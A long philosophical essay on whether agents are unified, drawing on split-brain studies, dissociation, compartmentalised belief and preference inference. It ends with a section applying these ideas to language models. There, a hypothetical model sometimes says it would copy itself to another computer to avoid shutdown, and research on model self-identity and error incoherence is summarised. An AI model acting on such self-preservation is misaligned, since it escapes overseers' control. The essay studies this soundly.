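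Millgram's starkest example is a Jewish philosophy professor in Germany in the 1930s. The professor has always taken his old supervisor's advice, ignored wild rumours, and kept politics out of career decisions. Then he loses his post and has to wear a star. His supervisor tells him that things are bound to improve, and he hears outlandish rumours about Jews taken away by the police. His policies all favour staying. If he drops them all and leaves the country, he decides without the authority of any policy, so it is hard to see how the decision could be fully his own on Bratman's account. But Millgram considers it a clear case of a man thinking for himself.

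In *One Self per Customer?*, Lumsden and Ulatowski note Bratman's reply that someone in this position would normally still have general policies about how to think when everything changes. Millgram had considered one such policy, which was to stop, look and listen in an emergency. He objects that it helps only people who recognise the emergency, and that stopping is sometimes the wrong response. He adds that artificial intelligence researchers in the 1980s tried to produce intelligent behaviour from a large enough set of rules, and gave up.

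A firm policy can also be a trap. Millgram tells of a businessman in the Baltic states who was profiting so much from military contracts before the Second World War that he passed up chances to emigrate. The man, who did not survive the war, later compared himself to a monkey that reaches into a cage for a banana and stays caught because it won't let go.

These examples show that people sometimes decide well without a policy and that some who have one still decide badly. They are weaker evidence that a different agent takes over afterwards. The professor presumably already wanted to live and to protect his family while he was marking essays, but he had not yet had to choose between those aims and his career.

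Such upheavals are also fairly rare. The philosopher Heather Douglas suspects in *Resisting the Great Endarkenment* that many people, perhaps most, never change careers substantially. Millgram also makes an exception for changes that are routine enough. An employee who is professional at work and domestic at home may well have a policy of switching between the two on the commute, and the surgeon may have a similar policy for Thursdays.

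The claim that people with several roles often have no common scale for comparing them is probably true, but this is usually harmless. Shea's guest at the buffet lost both food and respect by repeatedly trading one for the other at changing rates. The surgeon rarely faces such trades because her roles rarely compete for the same evening. But if the hospital starts calling her in on Thursdays, she will have to decide which concerts to miss. Without a fairly steady way of deciding, she could become both a worse surgeon and a worse fiddler.

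### Narrative threads

Lumsden and Ulatowski extend the idea from agency to the self and apply it to uneventful days. They start from the view, held by Dennett and others, that the story someone tells herself about her life makes her the self she is. In their version, she has many such stories, which they call narrative threads, and needs no master story containing them all.

A thread includes feelings, values and ways of interpreting events, so it can explain behavior that a policy can't. A commuter who accuses a railway employee of incompetence may be reacting to months of delays and cold carriages, without having adopted any policy about railway employees. Threads can also outlast Millgram's segments. For example, a lecturer's working life stops for dinner with her partner and resumes the next morning. Lumsden and Ulatowski therefore picture a life as a rope, in which many threads run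 side by side.

People couldn't get through a day if their threads were unconnected. Normally they switch between threads as the situation requires, without noticing. One thread can also refer to another, as when an entrepreneur at work thinks of himself as one of the people with a family. Threads may blend for an evening, as when an employee brings an artistic, liberal spouse to a conservative firm's party. Some plans, such as when to leave for work, belong to more than one thread. People sometimes use the wrong thread for a situation, as when a manager scolds her children for lateness in the tone of a formal warning.

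Lumsden and Ulatowski deny that everyone has a master story just because an honest autobiography would join the threads of a life into one. They argue that such a story would be too long and clumsy to guide anyone's actions as they happen. This is a good answer, since a biographer can impose a plot on almost any life afterwards. They allow that someone whose religious ideal shaped everything she did might live by a single story, but warn that she might also be deceiving herself.

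### Roles that last for years

Kennett and Matthews (2003), in *The Unity and Disunity of Agency*, put much more weight on unity. Like Korsgaard, they argue that effective agency requires unity of purpose at each moment and over time, and they add that social life depends on it. Parents, teachers, engineers and artists have to think of themselves as holding a role for years and as subject to its demands. In their view, someone who could not fill any such role would have a life deficient in value.

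Kennett and Matthews's example of disunified agency is dissociation, in which memories, experiences and actions that normally belong together become disconnected. In dissociative identity disorder, formerly called multiple personality disorder, a person seems to alternate between identities, and one identity may not remember what another did. Kennett and Matthews think treatment for such conditions should aim to restore unified agency. One patient they discuss, Mary, could not sustain important parts of social life.

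Lumsden and Ulatowski accept this account of Mary but reject the lesson. Someone can be a teacher by day and a parent in the evening for decades, if each role has its own unity of purpose and she moves between them at the right moments. They say something similar about one kind of bipolar disorder. Everyone's mood changes, and most people's moods respond to the situation, but a manic patient may be as elated at a funeral as at a party.

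The two sides are mostly answering different questions, so both could be right. Kennett and Matthews mainly make a claim about what is good for agents. They call unity something that people rationally strive for, which implies that not every agent already has it. Lumsden and Ulatowski describe what agents are like, claiming that people function without one overall story.

They disagree about how much unity a role requires, and parenthood is a good test. Suppose a teacher is explaining fractions when her son's school rings to say that he has fallen off a wall. If she were a parent only at home, the call would mean nothing to her. Her roles must be connected enough for her to see at once that the call matters more than the lesson, but she doesn't need a ranking of everything she values in both roles.

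### One person or several

Whether someone with dissociative identity disorder is one agent can matter in court. In *Establishing Personal Identity in Cases of DID*, Matthews (2003) describes American defendants who argued that their dominant personality could not appreciate the wrongness of what another personality had done. The defence succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

Michelle Maiese argues in *Dissociative Identity Disorder, Ambivalence, and Responsibility* (2016) that a defendant with dissociative identity disorder is a single person with a delusion that some of her actions are not her own. The defendant's deepest needs and desires conflict, and her several personalities are a response to that conflict. She may therefore fall short of ordinary responsibility for a crime even though nobody else committed it.

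Braude warns against inferring that dissociative identity disorder reveals parts that everyone has, because dissociation may create the identities rather than uncover them. If someone breaks a table in half with an axe, it doesn't follow that a carpenter made the table by joining those two halves. The warning is also relevant to patients whose brains a surgeon has divided.

### The classic split-brain experiments

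The two halves of the brain communicate mainly through a thick band of nerve fibres called the corpus callosum, which surgeons sometimes cut to control severe epilepsy. In the 1960s Roger Sperry, Michael Gazzaniga and others began testing patients who had had this operation. Their tests relied on how the brain is wired: each half receives input from the opposite side of the visual field and controls the opposite hand. In most people, only the left half can speak.

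*No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* (Bekir, Hopf and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical result in which an experimenter shows a patient the word "hot" on the left and "dog" on the right. The patient reports seeing only "dog", but when asked to draw with the left hand, draws a fire. No patient ever reports the combined meaning, a hot dog. Touch gives similar results. One of the researchers told UC Santa Barbara that patients who can't name a comb in their left hand will still run it through their hair if told to use what they are holding.

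As Rovane pointed out, the division hardly shows outside the laboratory. According to de Haan and colleagues (2020), in *Split-Brain*, patients behave ordinarily in company and say they feel unchanged, though nobody has systematically observed their daily lives in much detail. Most of the exceptions are anecdotes from soon after surgery. In one well-known case, a patient pulled his trousers up with one hand and down with the other.

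In the experiments, both halves of the brain usually have the same aim, to do what the experimenter asks, but different information. The fiddle-playing surgeon is almost the reverse, because she knows the same facts in the operating theatre and on stage but judges success differently. The trousers case is harder to reconcile with the idea of a single agent, because the two hands seem to have had different aims.

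### Patients who could answer with either hand

In *Split brain*, Pinto and colleagues (2017) tested two patients whose corpus callosum had no intact fibres. As expected, the patients could not compare an item on the left of the visual field with one on the right. But they could report an item anywhere in the visual field, in speech or with either hand. This did not fit the classic account, on which the speaking half of the brain should have had no information about items on the left. Pinto and colleagues concluded that cutting the corpus callosum divides perception but leaves one conscious agent.

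Volz and Gazzaniga (2018) reply that the two halves may have been helping each other. In cross-cueing, one half makes a movement or sound that the other half can notice. If the left hand runs a thumb along a comb, for example, the speaking half can hear the teeth. Experiments on monkeys in 1968 suggested that crude information about where things are may also cross through the midbrain, which the operation leaves connected. That could explain how patients pointed to the right place. It explains less fully how they identified what was there, unless they had only a few possibilities to choose from.

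*Visual integration across fixation* describes a patient, DDC, who was very poor at matching two items across the middle of the visual field but felt confident about his answers. When a task forced him to work deliberately, one step at a time, he could combine information from both sides, which other people's brains do automatically.

### One centimetre of fibres

Bekir and colleagues compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut in surgery with a man, BT, who still had about one centimetre of it at the back. That part is usually associated with vision, so they expected BT to combine what he saw but not what he felt. In one test, the researchers touched a finger on one of a blindfolded patient's hands. The patient then had to show where the touch was, using either the same hand or the other one.

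| Patient | Corpus callosum | Correct with the same hand | Correct with the other hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| BT | About 1 cm left | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| NR | Fully cut | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| TJ | Fully cut | 26 of 26 | 4 of 30 |
| LJ | Fully cut | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 |

BT showed no sign of disconnection on the other tests either. This is consistent with brain scans reported in *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*. Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that activity in the two halves of the brain stayed widely coordinated even in a patient with one centimetre of the corpus callosum left, but not in patients with complete cuts.

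TJ behaved very differently from BT. When the researchers put an object in her left hand, she said she felt nothing, although that hand could locate a touch accurately. She could not arrange four coloured blocks into a square with her right hand, and she said something was wrong with her vision. Her left hand then quickly copied most of the patterns. The speaking half of her brain seems to have invented an explanation for a failure it did not understand.

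TJ's touch scores are strong evidence of disconnection, but some of the other results rest on only a few trials. NR named three of the five objects placed in his left hand, when guessing would have produced about one. Bekir and colleagues count this as a failure because it falls just short of statistical significance. BT is also a single case, and the team first tested him nearly six years after his operation. Earlier patients with a similar remnant showed some disconnection when tested within six months of surgery, so BT's brain may have needed years to adapt.

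Bekir and colleagues found no sign in their patients of the unity that Pinto's team reported, and they suspect that cross-cueing produced that result. But Pinto's two patients could still have passed a test that Bekir's three failed, and Pinto's team claimed only that the textbook pattern is not universal.

### How many minds

In 1971 the philosopher Thomas Nagel considered five ways of counting a split-brain patient's minds, in *Brain Bisection and the Unity of Consciousness*. He found a problem with each:

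- The speaking half has a mind and the other half is an automaton. But the mute half can draw, choose objects and follow simple instructions. If an animal could do all that, we would say that it had a mind.
- The speaking half has a mind, and the mute half has experiences that belong to no mind. But those experiences work together to guide purposeful behaviour, and it is unclear what else a mind would add.
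- The patient has two minds. But in everyday life the patient walks, talks and makes plans like one person.
- The patient has one mind with strangely separated contents. But it is hard to imagine being someone who sees "hot" and sees "dog" without being able to tell that they saw both.
- The patient has one mind in daily life and two during experiments. But an experimenter changes only what reaches the patient's senses, which hardly seems enough to create a second mind.

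Nagel concluded that no whole number of minds fits the facts. He also suggested that people are too confident about their own unity, which may depend only on how well the parts of their brains work together.

BT's case supports that suggestion. If a surgeon cut BT's remaining fibres one at a time, BT would presumably end up in something like TJ's condition, and it would be odd if cutting one particular fibre turned one mind into two. Bekir and colleagues think there may be a threshold below which performance collapses. But that would be a threshold in how well information travels, and we would still have to decide whether to call it the beginning of a second mind.

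In *Self-Consciousness and "Split" Brains* (2018), Elizabeth Schechter argues that a split-brain patient contains two thinkers, because each half of the brain supports its own experiences, beliefs and intentions. But she thinks the two thinkers together are one person, because being a person also depends on how one is aware of oneself. Neither thinker distinguishes itself from the other, and each takes itself to be the whole human being.

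This helps with a puzzle that de Haan and colleagues raise. Both halves of a patient's brain can recognise a photograph of the patient's face as their own. They argue that if the mute half were conscious, it would surely have made itself known somehow. On Schechter's view, it would have no reason to because it already thinks it is the patient. The speaking half does not suspect a second mind either. When TJ's right hand failed with the blocks, she blamed her eyes and did not suggest that another mind might do better.

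Schechter's solution seems right about how split-brain patients live, though it would be less convincing if their two hands regularly worked against each other, because two thinkers with lasting disagreements would have a reason to start distinguishing themselves from each other.

### Forms of disunity

In practice, an observer has to start from what people do, since a person's standards and inner stories are not on view. At least five patterns of behaviour can suggest that no single point of view governs a person:

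| Form | What an observer might see | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Alternation over time | Aims change although the situation has not, and earlier decisions lose their hold | Mary; Ana, if her evening and morning selves really have different aims |
| Different aims in different settings | Conduct is steady within each setting, but nothing steady governs trades between settings | The surgeon in the band; the entrepreneur and father; the professor before and after he leaves Germany |
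| Two controllers at once | Two responses to the same question, each sensible given different information | The patient who says "dog" and draws a fire; TJ |
| Deadlock | Nothing gets done, although several outcomes would be better than none | The trousers, while both hands pull equally hard; Ana, if she lies awake from six to seven, neither running nor sleeping |
| One part undoing another's work | Effort in one direction, then effort to reverse it | Ana, if she sets and cancels the alarm every day for a month; the trousers, if each hand wins in turn |

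BT is not in the table because nothing he did in the tests fits any row. Ana appears three times because each row describes a stretch of behaviour, and one person can show several in a week. She does not appear as two controllers at once because she does only one thing at six o'clock.

She also differs from TJ in what she can report. If someone asked Ana at six who set the alarm and why, she could give all of the previous evening's reasons and still stay in bed. TJ could not say what her left hand was holding, because the half of her brain that produces speech lacked that information. So if Ana is divided, the division is only in her aims, and to an observer she would look very much like one person who wants two things.

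## When to explain behaviour by dividing the system into parts

If a divided person can look just like one person who wants two things, an observer needs a good reason to say that anyone is divided. Davidson offers one in "Paradoxes of Irrationality" (1982, collected in *Problems of Rationality*, 2004), where he argues that we can explain certain irrational acts only by supposing that the mind has parts.

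### A cause that is not a reason

Davidson starts with a story from Freud. A man walking in a park trips over a branch and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he thinks the branch may be sticking out of the hedge, so he gets off, walks back and puts it where he found it. His behaviour is fussy, but he has a reason for each step.

In Davidson's next version of the story, the man considers the time and trouble involved and concludes that, all things considered, he ought to stay on the tram. He goes back anyway. He still has a reason for going back, since the branch might hurt someone, but he has already judged that reason weaker than the reasons for staying. He also accepts the principle that one should do what one judges best on the whole. His desire to move the branch, which he has already weighed as a reason, now also acts as a mere cause, because it makes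 him ignore the principle without giving him a reason to reject it.

Wishful thinking is a simpler case. A young man would love to have shapely calves, and so comes to believe that he has them. His wish causes the belief but gives him no evidence for it.

Such cases are hard to explain. We normally explain what people do by citing beliefs and desires that make it reasonable, but an explanation that made the man's return to the park fully reasonable would leave nothing irrational to explain. We could instead cite an event in his brain, but brain events described in physical terms are neither reasonable nor unreasonable, so this explanation would also leave out the irrationality. Davidson concludes that we need a mental cause that is not a reason for its effect.

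Causes like this are common when two people are involved. Suppose I want you to come into my garden, so I grow a beautiful flower. You want a closer look, so you come in. My desire caused yours, but it wasn't your reason for coming in, and you may not even have known about it. Davidson suggests that something similar can happen within one mind. One set of the man's attitudes supports staying on the tram and another supports going back, and the second set can influence him without giving the first any reason to change.

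Davidson allows these parts to share beliefs, doesn't require them to be little agents, and has no view about how many there are or how long they last. But each part must be more consistent than the whole mind, or dividing the mind would explain nothing. The boundary between two parts lies wherever the usual connection between causes and reasons breaks down.

This test seems to count too many cases as boundaries. Davidson himself points out that humming a tune can bring back a forgotten name. The tune is a mental cause of remembering the name but not a reason for it, yet nobody would call this irrational, and it would be odd to say that the tune and the name belong to different parts of the mind. He also sees a conflict between dividing the mind and the principle of charity, since the point of the division is to allow for inconsistency. He answers that charity allows a little irrationality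 but not a lot.

Some strange behaviour can be explained without dividing the agent into parts. Davidson once came home from work and walked into the house next door, thinking it was his own. He was slightly surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, but accepted when she offered him a drink. He noticed that the furniture had been rearranged and supposed that his wife had done it. Then he saw that much of the furniture was new, and finally that the room was a mirror image of his own. His false assumption that he was at home explains everything he did, although he thinks that, by his own standards, he should have questioned it sooner.

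### Compartments

Lewis's *Logic for Equivocators* describes an inconsistency that doesn't involve temptation or wishful thinking. Lewis used to think that a certain street ran roughly east to west, that a nearby railway ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. Someone with these beliefs might never notice the contradiction, because he never uses all three at once.

Several philosophers have explained such cases with compartments, which are sets of beliefs or aims that guide behaviour in some situations but not others. According to *Fragmentation and Representation Processing*, Robert Stalnaker argued that compartments partly explain why people don't know everything that follows from what they believe. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan (2021) recommends them whenever people can use information for some purposes but not others.

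Such people need not be inconsistent. Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, describe Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she is the person in 23-H. If someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't remember. A simple list of Jack's beliefs can't capture this. If the list includes the belief that Beatrice Ogden lives in 23-H, Jack should be able to answer both questions, and if it doesn't, he should be able to answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore use a table of what information Jack can use in each kind of situation. They compare his memory to a phone book, in which it is easy to look up a person's number but very hard to find a person from their number.

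Norby, in *Against fragmentation*, doubts that compartments explain anything. Norby thinks that calling a compartment active just means that its beliefs are guiding behaviour. If so, saying that Lewis acts on a belief only when its compartment is active tells us only that he acts on it when he is disposed to. We could add a list of the situations in which he uses each belief, but then we could predict his behaviour from the list alone, without the compartments.

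Norby also thinks compartments are unlikely to match any divisions psychologists have found. For example, people seem to store knowledge about animals in a different memory system from knowledge about tools. A picture of an octopus may remind someone of what she knows about octopuses but not of what she knows about spiders. If her beliefs about the two conflict, a boundary between compartments would have to fall within the animal system.

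He also argues that the theory can't distinguish believing something from going along with it. Suppose someone tells you that the man with the gold tooth stole his hat. You know the tooth isn't gold, but to keep the conversation moving, you talk as if it were. You then act as if the tooth is gold in some situations and not in others, and under the theory that is enough to count as believing it.

Elga and Rayo answer the charge of triviality by saying that the situations in a table should be narrow enough to account for what Jack does, but broad enough to describe him systematically. A table with a separate row for every question anyone had ever asked Jack would only record his answers. A row for all questions that give a name and ask for an apartment number would also let us predict how he will do with other neighbours. This seems a good answer, though a critic could still say that the prediction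 comes from the row and the compartment adds nothing to it.

If Lewis holds conflicting beliefs only because he keeps them in compartments and uses them separately, he should notice the conflict when he tries to draw the street and the railway on one map. Rayo and Elga argue in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* that rationality often requires people to think in ways that unify their minds like this. If Lewis drew the map, saw the conflict and still went on using all three beliefs, separate use could not be the whole explanation.

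Even so, we can be too quick to explain away an inconsistency by adding another compartment. For example, a writer who believes each claim in her book but expects the book to contain a mistake seems to have reasonable but inconsistent beliefs. Lai (2025), in *Fragmentation and the Preface Paradox*, argues that no reasonable beliefs in this case are really inconsistent. That may be right, but we should then ask whether a theory with enough compartments could fit any behaviour at all.

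### Enough rankings to fit anything

Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, answer a version of this question exactly. They consider someone who chooses one option from every subset of a fixed set of options, and ask how many rankings we need to explain the choices. A ranking explains a choice if it puts the chosen option above everything else available.

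Suppose, for example, that the guest at the sports camp, who prefers running to swimming, swimming to cycling, and cycling to running, chooses running when all three are available. No single ranking can explain her choices, because a ranking that puts running first puts it above cycling, and she prefers cycling to running. Two rankings can explain them, one with the order running, swimming, cycling and the other with that order reversed.

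| Available | She chooses | Ranking that explains it |
|---|---|---|
| Running and swimming | Running | First |
| Swimming and cycling | Swimming | First |
| Cycling and running | Cycling | Second |
| All three | Running | First |

We could have explained her choices with two selves whatever she had chosen, so our success does not show that she has one self who loves running and another who loves cycling. She could choose either option from each of the three pairs and any of the three options from the full set, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns. One ranking can explain only six of them, but two rankings can explain all 24.

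Kalai and colleagues prove that with n options, n − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the guest's choices. The proof starts with an option that she does not choose when everything is available, such as swimming. Each of the other options gets a ranking with that option first and swimming second. If she chooses running or cycling, the ranking that starts with her choice explains it. If she chooses swimming, some other option must be unavailable, and the ranking that starts with the missing option puts swimming above everything else that remains.

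So with ten sports, nine rankings can explain any pattern of choices. Kalai and colleagues also show that, as the number of options grows, the proportion of patterns that fewer rankings can explain shrinks towards zero. If two rankings explained all of someone's choices among thirty sports, that would be a real discovery, because hardly any patterns are that simple.

Even if several rankings explain a person's choices, that doesn't show that the person is divided. In one example, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only chicken and steak, but steak when it also offers frogs' legs. Two rankings explain this, but an undivided diner could make the same choices by taking frogs' legs as a sign that the kitchen can be trusted with steak. Counting rankings can also make simple behaviour look complicated. Someone who always takes the second-largest slice of cake, so as not to seem greedy,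 is following one rule, but with 16 slices it takes four rankings to explain her choices.

Kalai and colleagues admit that counting rankings is crude. They add that the two rankings for the diner are appealing partly because it is easy to say when each applies. Elga and Rayo want much the same from the rows in their table.

### One record and three sets of aims

Kalai's method assumes that people choose what they rank highest. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They treat behaviour as the product of a goal and a planner, meaning whatever turns the goal into actions, including any biases and mistakes. They ask whether someone who knew exactly what a person would do in every situation could work out that person's goal.

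Suppose Ana sets her alarm every evening and switches it off every morning. At least three explanations fit perfectly:

- She is rational, and what she wants is to set the alarm in the evening and switch it off in the morning.
- She is anti-rational, so she always does what she wants least, and her goal is the exact opposite.
- She has no goal and just follows a rule that tells her what to do at each time of day.

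We can construct three such explanations for anyone. For the first, we give every action the person would take a score of 1 and every other action a score of 0, and suppose she always picks the action with the highest score. For the second, we reverse the scores and suppose she always picks the action with the lowest. For the third, we leave out the scores and keep only the list of what she does. Because the three explanations make the same predictions in every situation, watching her for longer won't help us choose between them.

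Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does little to help us choose among the three explanations of Ana's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Any explanation that fits Ana's behaviour contains enough information to work out what she does, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour. Each of the three explanations is that description plus a few extra lines, so they are all about as simple as an explanation can be.

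The sensible explanation is that Ana wants both fitness and sleep, but gives too much weight to whatever is close. A full version would also have to specify how large this bias is, and whether it is stronger when she is tired or the weather is bad. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that such details make sensible explanations longer than the three odd ones. They do prove that reversing both the goal and the planner adds very little length. We therefore can't use simplicity to tell whether Ana is trying to get fit and often failing, or trying to stay unfit and often failing at that. These results depend on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one that expresses the sensible explanation in a single character.

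People nevertheless often agree about what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which goals are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like, and that they can't have learned these assumptions just from observing behaviour. For example, we assume that Ana would rather be fit than unfit. Davidson's principle of charity is a similar kind of assumption.

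Dividing Ana into an evening part and a morning part doesn't avoid the problem, because we can explain each part's behaviour in the same three ways, which gives nine combinations. So even a very successful division would not be enough to establish what the parts want.

However, the result is a problem only when we choose between explanations that predict the same behaviour. The explanations that Ana is divided and that she is erratic can predict quite different behaviour.

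### Twenty answers

Suppose Ana's running partner asks her at ten every evening whether she will come for a run the next morning, and asks again at six that morning. After ten days he has 20 answers, and 10 of them are "yes".

An observer who has kept no record of when Ana gave each answer can't tell whether she is erratic or divided. She may decide at random, as if by tossing a coin. Or she may have one part that always says yes and another that always says no, each equally likely to be in charge on any occasion. Both explanations give every possible sequence of 20 answers a probability of 1 in 2<sup>20</sup>, and asking her another thousand times would not show which is right.

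Suppose he did record the times, and that all ten evening answers were "yes" and all ten morning answers were "no". On a more specific theory, one part is in charge in the evening and the other in the morning, and each gives the wrong answer 5 per cent of the time. The probability of these 20 answers is then 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 36 per cent. For the coin, it is still 1 in 1,048,576. The record is about 376,000 times more likely on the theory of two parts than on the theory of the coin.

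Each exception divides this figure by 19, because the theory gives an expected answer a probability of 0.95 and an unexpected one a probability of 0.05. With three exceptions, the odds favour the theory of two parts by about 55 to 1. With five, they favour the coin by nearly 7 to 1. If half of the evening answers and half of the morning answers were "yes", the odds would favour the coin by about 16 million to 1.

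The figure of 376,000 does not yet include a penalty for complexity, which depends on how Ana's partner arrived at the theory. There are 1,048,576 ways to assign 20 occasions to two parts, and whatever the record, one of them will fit it perfectly. If he was willing to accept any of them, he has to average over them all, including those that fit badly. Each answer then has a probability of one half again, and the advantage over the coin disappears. But if he had considered only 100 possible divisions, such as evenings and mornings, weekdays and weekends, or wet and dry days, he could divide by 100 and still have an advantage of at least 3,760 to 1.

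If we invent a compartment after seeing the behaviour and don't restrict when it is active, its fit with that behaviour is no evidence for it. Its fit with behaviour can be strong evidence if we can say beforehand when the compartment will be active.

Still, beating the coin shows only that the time of day matters. A single agent who overvalues whatever is close would also say yes in the evening and no in the morning. Ana's partner can test this by asking her at six in the morning about the next day's run. With the same values and discounting as before, the next day's sleep is worth 6/25, or 0.24, when he asks, and the next day's run is worth 10/28, or about 0.36. A single agent would therefore refuse to run today but agree to run tomorrow, whereas a morning part that always preferred sleep would refuse both. So if Ana usually says "not today, but tomorrow", there is little reason to give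 her a morning part.

### Two prophets in one book

A division is also more believable if it explains more than the behaviour that first suggested it. Koppel, Akiva and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised Decomposition of a Document into Authorial Components*, tested this on texts whose true division was known. They took the 52 chapters of Jeremiah and the 48 chapters of Ezekiel, two biblical books of prophecy that date from roughly the same period and that scholars think are each mostly by one writer. They mixed the chapters together, removed the labels, and had a program sort them into two groups.

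At first, the program grouped chapters that used similar words. This was little better than guessing, probably because chapters can share words for many reasons, including their subject. Bible scholars often look instead at which of several synonyms a writer uses, so Koppel and colleagues tried the same thing. They found Hebrew synonyms using the King James Bible, which almost always translates synonyms with the same English word. The program then compared two chapters only on ideas that both mentioned. If only one chapter mentioned fear, this had no effect, but if both used different Hebrew words for fear, they counted as less alike.

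Some chapters contained too few synonyms to place confidently, so the researchers used the 74 clearest chapters to train a second program, which learned how often common biblical words appeared in each group. This program then sorted all 100 chapters.

| Method | Chapters in the right group |
|---|---|
| All words | 51 of 100 |
| Synonyms | 91 of 100 |
| Synonyms, then common words | 99 of 100 |

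Synonyms are useful because a writer's choices among synonyms tend to go together. Hebrew has two words each for "corner", "oblation" and "planted", and chapters that use one of the words for "corner" also tend to use a particular word for each of the other two. The choice of a word for "corner" doesn't determine the word for "planted", but the pattern is easy to explain if there were two writers with different habits.

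The researchers also tried a harder test, in which they alternated passages of random length from the two books without giving the program the boundaries between them. The program assigned 2,178 of the 2,637 verses to one book or the other and made only 14 mistakes. Most of the verses it left unassigned were near the switches between books.

They then applied the method to the first five books of the Bible, which include the flood story. Most scholars divide these books into material by priestly writers and everything else. The program's division matched theirs for more than 90 per cent of the verses on which scholars agree. This is good evidence that the scholars have found a real difference in style, though, unlike with Jeremiah and Ezekiel, there is no known answer to check it against.

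In all of these tests, Koppel and colleagues told the program to find two groups. It would presumably have produced two groups even from a book by one author, and they leave the question of how to determine the right number to later research. They also say that readers who believe Moses wrote all five books can take the program to have separated two styles rather than two writers.

The same reasoning applies to Ana. We would have more reason to believe in a morning part if other attitudes changed along with her attitude to running. For example, every morning she might also want to leave her job, and every evening she might want to keep it. But tiredness could explain that too, just as one writer could have two styles. Tiredness would be a less plausible explanation if she hid her running shoes one morning and got up the next morning to check that they were still hidden.

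## What inconsistent answers show about language models

Ana is at least one human being, however many parts she has, but with a language model it is less clear what the single thing is. A language model is a program that learned to predict text by training on the writings of a vast number of people. Companies then train it further to reply as a helpful assistant. Because it normally picks its words partly at random, it can answer the same question differently each time.

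### What the candidate agent is

Suppose someone asks a model in twenty separate conversations whether it would copy itself to another computer to avoid being switched off. The answer is no in seventeen conversations and yes in three. Whether an agent has contradicted itself depends on what we count as the agent.

| Candidate agent | What happened |
|---|---|
| The weights, which are the numbers that training produced and that every conversation uses | One agent gave two incompatible answers |
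| A single conversation | Twenty agents disagreed, and each may be consistent |
| A persona, meaning the character the model is playing | Either one character wavered, or a different character answered three times |
| The model together with its instructions, memory and tools | One agent contradicted itself, if these were the same all twenty times |

Rovane would presumably deny that the weights are one agent, because the twenty conversations can't take one another's answers into account and so don't deliberate from one point of view. Dennett could accept the weights as one agent if treating them that way helped us predict what all the conversations would contain. Within a single conversation, the model's earlier statements are part of its input, so it is easier to hold the model to them.

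The boundary also affects what self-preservation would mean. A model that identified with its weights might resist their deletion, but one that identified with a character might not mind the deletion if a newer model kept the character going.

Researchers gave each of 15 models a written description of what it was, then asked how it would feel about switching to other descriptions, on a scale from −2 to 2. Descriptions of the model as its weights and as a character scored 0.59 and 0.58 on average. A version of the weights description with contradictions added scored −1.72. In a second experiment, the researchers described six boundaries for what counts as the model, including the conversation and the whole family of models. Models usually preferred to keep the boundary they started with.

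A follow-up experiment with five models used contradictory versions of all six boundaries. Models rated these poorly as alternatives, but surprisingly, when they started with a contradictory description, it got their highest average rating in 36 of 48 set-ups. Most of this effect came from GPT-4o and Grok 4.3. GPT-4o rarely mentioned any contradiction, and Grok tended to point out contradictions in every description except its own. Claude Opus 4.6 usually pointed them out in its own, but sometimes explained them away as a useful tension.

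The fact that a model keeps a description of itself is therefore weak evidence that the description is true of it, or even that it could be true of anything. How the model's answers vary is more informative.

### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

The AI researcher Sohl-Dickstein (2023) suggested that entities tend to become less coherent as they become smarter. If so, a very capable AI is more likely to be a "hot mess" than to pursue the wrong goal with superhuman skill. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this by asking models the same questions many times and dividing their errors into bias and variance. Bias is how far a model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. With squared errors, the total error is the square of the bias plus the variance. The researchers call variance's share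 of the total "error-incoherence".

For example, suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has an average squared error of 9, all from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 the other half also has an average squared error of 9, but its average answer is right, so all the error is variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 12 and 14 has a squared bias of 9 and a variance of 1, so its incoherence is 0.1.

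Hägele and colleagues applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions in science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from models released in 2025. In every setting, the longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors were. Long attempts were also more incoherent than short attempts at the same question, although they were about equally accurate. This suggests that the pattern isn't only due to harder questions taking more reasoning.

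The results for size were mixed. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors on easy questions and somewhat less coherent errors on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As these models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, which suggests they learned the right destination sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

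The measure has an awkward feature, which is easiest to see in the programming tasks. A program scores 1 for each test it passes and 0 for each it fails, and the target is always 1. Compare two models on a task with a single test:

| Passes the test | Average error | Squared bias | Variance | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times in 10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 1 time in 10 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

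Each model gives the same answer nine times out of ten, so they are equally predictable. The first model's incoherence is nine times as high only because its usual answer is right.

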